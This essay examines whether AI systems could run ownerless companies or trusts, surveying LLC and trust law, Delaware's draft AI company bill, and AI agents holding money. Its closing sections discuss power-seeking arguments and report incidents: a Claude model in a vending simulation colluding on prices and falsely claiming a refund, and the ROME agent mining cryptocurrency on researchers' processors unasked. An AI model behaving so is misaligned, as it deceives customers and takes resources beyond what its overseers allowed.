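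Competitors can take customers from a badly run brewer, but neither competition nor the other checks force a successful company to pay out its profits. Novo Holdings has built up 238 billion kroner of investments outside the companies it controls, and Danish law sets no deadline for the foundation to spend them.

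## Companies and trusts under the control of an AI system

The foundations that control Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk have no owners, but people on their boards decide what to do with the money. An AI system could not simply take their place, because US law does not let software own property, sign a contract or sue in its own name. A company can do all three, so legal scholars have asked whether software could control a company that has no human owner or manager.

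### A company with no members

A limited liability company (LLC), a common form of business in the United States, is owned by its members and makes decisions under a contract called the operating agreement. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Bayern (2014) pointed out that Bitcoin already lets a program hold and send money without a bank account. Bayern suggested that the program could also take part in the legal system through an LLC if the operating agreement bound the company to follow the program's decisions and the last member left. The company would own the money, and the program would decide how to use it.

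The company would be the legal person, and only in the sense that it could own things, make contracts and go to court. Bayern does not claim that the program would become a person.

State laws generally dissolve an LLC that goes too long without members. The default limit is 90 days under the uniform act that more than 20 states have used as a model, and 180 days in New York. Virginia's law sets no default limit. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that an operating agreement can change the uniform act's 90-day limit, because the act's list of dissolution rules that members may not alter omits it. Legislators had situations other than AI control in mind, such as companies that lawyers register in advance and keep for a future buyer. In Technical.ly, the scholars Gervais and Nay give the example of an LLC whose partners have all died.

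The founder of such a company may still have a claim on its money. Under the uniform act, a member who leaves normally keeps the right to receive any distributions but loses the right to vote. If the program never makes a distribution, the founder cannot demand one, so the company would be ownerless in the same sense as a university.

### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted Bayern's reading of the law and found it alarming. LoPucki expects companies controlled by software to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over people, because the police cannot arrest a program and the threat of prison does not deter it. A company would also give the program an identity, so customers and suppliers might never learn that they were dealing with software.

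LoPucki argues that four features of company law make this hard to prevent:

- software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries
- a company can quickly move its legal home to another state or country
- governments, especially in the United States, often do not know who controls the companies they register
- states compete for registrations, so a strict state would lose business to a lenient one

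A 2021 law could have helped US authorities learn more by requiring most small companies to report who controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

However, a criminal who uses software does not need a memberless company, because an ordinary company registered under a false name would hide the software just as well. Closing the gap in LLC law would therefore do little to prevent crime. The gap matters more for the accumulation of wealth, because a company with no owner could keep profits that a criminal owner would eventually want to take out.

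### Whether courts would allow it

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubts that courts would accept a memberless company run by software. New York's law, for example, defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern replies that a definition cannot override the more specific rules in the same law, which let an LLC exist without members for a time.

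Bayern is probably right that the wording leaves room for such a company. But a judge could let an LLC survive for 90 days while a dead member's family finds a successor, and still refuse to let it continue forever without one. No court appears to have decided the question.

After dissolution, the company would continue to exist while somebody paid its debts and sold its property, which can take years. Anything left would then go to whoever had a right to distributions, so the surplus would finally have a claimant.

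If one state allowed these companies, others would probably have to deal with them, because US courts apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. Bayern (2019) also questions whether requiring an LLC to have members would change much. An LLC might have thousands of members who can act only if they all agree, which gives them almost no power.

Somebody would usually still be liable for harm such a company did, because courts can hold people responsible for their own part in it, including whoever released the program. But this helps a victim only if that person is alive, easy to find and able to pay. Liability also doesn't make a law-abiding company spend its money.

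*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains that a corporation's managers must be human, whereas another legal entity can manage an LLC. It proposes keeping this difference and allowing AI managers only in private, noncorporate firms, because corporations can do more damage.

### Purpose trusts and their enforcers

Bayern lists trust law as another possible route. In an ordinary trust, a trustee legally owns the property but must use it for a beneficiary, who can sue if the trustee does not. Courts traditionally rejected trusts that had a purpose but no beneficiary, because nobody could enforce them. They made an exception for charitable trusts, which the attorney general can enforce.

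Most US states now allow some purpose trusts that are not charitable, such as a trust to look after a pet or a grave. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most states have adopted in some form, generally limits them to 21 years. The founder can name someone to enforce the trust, and a court can appoint someone if the founder has not. Delaware lets these trusts last indefinitely, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust.

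Several offshore jurisdictions, including Jersey and the Cayman Islands, require a purpose trust to have an "enforcer", whose job is to make the trustee follow the trust's purpose. Under Cayman law, even a person who stands to benefit from such a trust cannot sue unless they are also an enforcer. An enforcer can stop a trustee from stealing but gains nothing by making the trustee spend, much like a state attorney general who oversees a charity.

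The Uniform Trust Code has a remedy for excess savings that charity law lacks. If a court finds that a purpose trust holds more than its purpose requires, the excess normally goes to the founder or the founder's heirs. New York has a similar rule for pets. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley, who died in 2007, left $12 million in trust for her dog. The dog's caretaker said $2 million would last more than ten years, and in 2008 a judge cut the trust to that amount. The other $10 million went to Helmsley's charitable foundation.

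A judge can estimate what a dog needs, but would find it much harder to decide how much money a trust needs to maintain and improve an AI system. More computing power might always improve the system, just as a university can always build a better laboratory.

Software cannot be a trustee or an enforcer, because both must be able to go to court. A human trustee could follow a program's advice but would still be legally responsible for the result. If a company run by software became the trustee, the question of who controlled that company would arise again.

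### Companies run through blockchains

Reyes (2021) examines how several states have changed their company laws for businesses run partly through code. Most of these businesses use a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, and smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that can hold and transfer crypto assets. Typically, owners of the organization's digital tokens vote on a proposal, and a smart contract carries out the result.

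Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets such a group register as an LLC managed by either its members or a smart contract. As first enacted, the law dissolved an organization that took no action for a year. The Marshall Islands passed its own law in 2022. In 2024 Wyoming added a nonprofit version for groups of at least 100 members, with a non-distribution constraint like a university's.

These laws do not let an AI system own anything. The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* notes that the laws assume human members. A conventional smart contract also follows rules that people have approved, and the members can usually vote to change them. But an AI agent chooses among actions that nobody listed in advance.

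### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI systems in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines the reasons legislators gave in Idaho and Utah. Federal courts have also decided that an AI system cannot be an inventor under patent law or an author under copyright law.

A later bill, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

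A simple ban on AI personhood might not prevent the company that Bayern describes, because the company would be the legal person and the software would only make its decisions. The Ohio bill would come closer by banning AI managers. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) recommend a more direct rule requiring natural persons to keep control.

The Institute for Family Studies (2026) warns that personhood could protect AI companies from liability for the harm their systems cause. A developer could then blame a legal person with no money to pay damages.

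### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware is considering the opposite approach. A June 2026 draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its legal manager. Companies could test AICs under state supervision for up to 30 months. According to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), no legislator had introduced the bill by November 19.

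An AIC would have exactly one member, which could be a person, a Delaware company or a Delaware statutory trust. The member would be entitled to the profits and could withdraw them as long as enough capital remained. The member could also close the AIC and collect whatever was left after it had paid its debts. If the member died or went bankrupt, the AIC would have no member and would have to close. The draft therefore rules out Bayern's memberless company.

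The draft might still allow an AIC with no human owner. An AIC could not be the member of another AIC, but the draft does not seem to exclude a nonprofit corporation as the member. The nonprofit would then be entitled to the AIC's profits, and nobody would be entitled to the nonprofit's profits. A human would still have to represent the nonprofit as the member, and people would presumably sit on its board.

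The draft presumes that an AI agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, so an AIC could not escape liability by arguing that software has no intentions. If the AIC had adequate capital, the member would generally not have to pay its debts unless the member used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. Delaware's secretary of state would set the minimum capital.

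Requiring each company to hold a minimum amount of money may not protect victims. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarizes a paper by Claudio Zucca, who argues that owners could divide a business among many thinly funded AI entities, because each costs almost nothing to create. Suppose a business has $10 million and one of its AI agents causes $5 million of harm. A single company could pay in full. If the owner had split the business into 100 companies with $100,000 each, the victim might collect only $100,000, or 2 percent of the damages.

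To prevent this, the draft requires the member to keep adding money so that the AIC has adequate capital, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this would make the member pay the whole $5 million, which seems to contradict another section that protects the member from the AIC's debts. Legislators would have to decide whether they meant the member to be liable.

Supporters say that giving AI agents a legal form would make them easier to hold responsible. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that it would give courts a defined entity against which to award damages. Both have a stake in the plan, since John Nay runs an AI company and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, who would chair the committee supervising the tests. The bill's principal drafter told Spotlight Delaware that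 it is also meant to protect owners from liability for what the AI does.

Much of the evidence from the tests would stay private because the draft exempts participants' records from Delaware's public records law. On October 26, James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

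### AI agents with money so far

The best-known case of crypto wealth linked to an AI agent is Truth Terminal, a chatbot built by Andy Ayrey in New Zealand. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October it began to promote GOAT, a new crypto token created by someone else, and admirers sent it some of the tokens. By November the GOAT tokens in circulation were worth more than $1 billion in total, though most belonged to other people. Ayrey controlled the chatbot's wallet, so the chatbot legally owned nothing, although news stories called it a millionaire.

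Trials of AI-run businesses have also kept people in legal control. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. In about a month the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Claude sold some goods at a loss, and staff persuaded it to give discounts. Later that year *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar system in its newsroom. The system gave away a PlayStation and lost hundreds of dollars.

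A larger experiment began in April 2026 at Andon Market, a San Francisco store. Quinn reports that an AI agent called Luna manages the store's inventory and prices and hires its employees. Luna cannot legally employ anyone or own the stock, so a person or company must do both and bear the store's losses.

In all these cases, people could have taken the money or switched the system off, so none tests what an AI agent would do with a surplus that nobody could claim.

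### Comparison with nonprofits

The table compares a nonprofit with the memberless company that Bayern describes and with an AIC that has a human member.

| | University or foundation | Memberless company run by AI | AIC with a human member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand the surplus | Nobody | Nobody | The member |
| Can it grow without a decision to save? | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the member takes money out |
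| Who can challenge it | Attorney general, tax authorities | Creditors, tax authorities, the state | The same, plus the member |
| Managers' pay | Can rise with the fund | None | None |
| Managers' prestige | Encourages growth and spending | Possibly none | Possibly none |
| Change of managers | Gradual | None, or sudden if the model changes | The member decides |
| Income tax | Mostly exempt | Probably taxed as a business | Taxed as a business |

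A company with no members most directly resembles a nonprofit in that nobody has a claim to its surplus. It can also grow without anyone deciding to save, as an endowment does. But a university has to pay professors every month to teach its students, while the software that controls a company may cost very little to run. Suppose a company with $1 million earns 7 percent a year before tax and spends $50,000 a year on its software. After thirty years it has about $2.9 million. If the software costs only $5,000 a year, it has about $7.1 million. The company would have to choose to spend the money on something else.

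Taxes would slow this growth, because a business does not get a charity's exemption. The United States also discourages corporations from hoarding by charging 20 percent on profits they keep beyond their reasonable needs in order to help shareholders avoid income tax. That tax might not apply to a company that has no shareholders to help.

Outside enforcement would probably be weaker than it is for nonprofits. An attorney general is responsible for checking that a charity spends its money on charity. A memberless business would have no charitable purpose to enforce, and the payout minimum for private foundations would not apply to it. As long as it paid its debts and taxes and obeyed the law, nobody would have legal grounds to object that it was saving too much.

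The motives of human managers apply less well to an AI agent. It has no salary that rises with profits, as hospital executives' pay does. It does not retire with a reputation for having built a larger endowment, and it has no reason to care what a fund was worth on the day it took over. But if it is instructed to protect the company or increase its assets, it may follow those instructions more consistently than any university president would.

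The people who supply the software could also bring human interests back in. A firm that charges a percentage of the assets its AI manages would earn more if the AI saved more, just as sponsors of donor-advised funds earn more when the funds hold more.

Turnover would work differently as well. A board that elects its own successors replaces a few members at a time, and its views may drift from the founder's over decades, while a program could apply the founder's instructions unchanged for just as long. But developers keep replacing their AI models, so somebody would have to choose the next one, and that person would have a good deal of control over a supposedly independent company. If the AI chose its own replacement, it would resemble such a board.

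Many companies might also run on the same model. Zucca warns that a single defect could then cause harm at all of them at once. A tendency to save too much could likewise affect thousands of companies at the same time, whereas universities at least have different trustees.

### Whether almost any goal makes money useful

An AI agent might accumulate money even without a salary or a reputation to protect. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that money, computing power and other resources help with almost any goal, so capable AI systems with very different goals would all try to acquire them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the same idea, known as instrumental convergence.

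Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As a simplified example, suppose an agent can spend its money now, which leads to one outcome, or keep it, which leaves nine others open. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, keeping the money is the better choice nine times out of ten, even if the agent does not value money for its own sake.

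One objection is that developers train an AI system to behave in particular ways, so its goals are not random, and they could train it to spend. *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, found the argument weak even for random goals. It showed a bias toward choices that leave more options open later, but no general bias toward acquiring resources. More money does not always mean more useful options, especially if getting it takes time or provokes opposition.

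The argument is also better at explaining why an agent would acquire money than why it would never spend it. An agent whose goal is to cure a disease should save money only while spending it later would do more good than spending it now, and an agent that must finish its work by 2030 has no use for money left over in 2031. Endless saving makes sense mainly for a goal with no end, such as keeping a company running forever. Trustees who want their university to last forever reason in much the same way.

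Some proposals for governing AI depend on agents wanting resources. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, 2026) proposes companies that humans own and AI systems run. Each company would hold the computing power its AI systems need. The AI systems should then respond to the threat of damages, because losing a lawsuit would leave the company with fewer of the resources they want. An agent that did not care about resources would be less likely to hoard them, but fines would also do less to restrain it.

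The evidence from AI models is mixed. The version of Claude that ran Anthropic's shop gave away too much to accumulate anything. In early 2026 Andon Labs gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, $500 to run a simulated vending business for a year and told it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. It finished with about $8,000 on average, but it also agreed on prices with competitors and falsely told a customer that it had sent a refund. These results show that a capable model can pursue money aggressively when told to, but not that it would do so for some other goal.

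A report on ROME, an AI agent trained by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, supports Omohundro's argument more directly. The researchers found that during training the agent had used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency, although this was not part of any of its tasks. They described it as a side effect of training the agent to use tools on its own. The case shows that an agent can acquire resources without instructions, but one incident gives little evidence of how often this happens, and the agent had no company in which to build up the proceeds.
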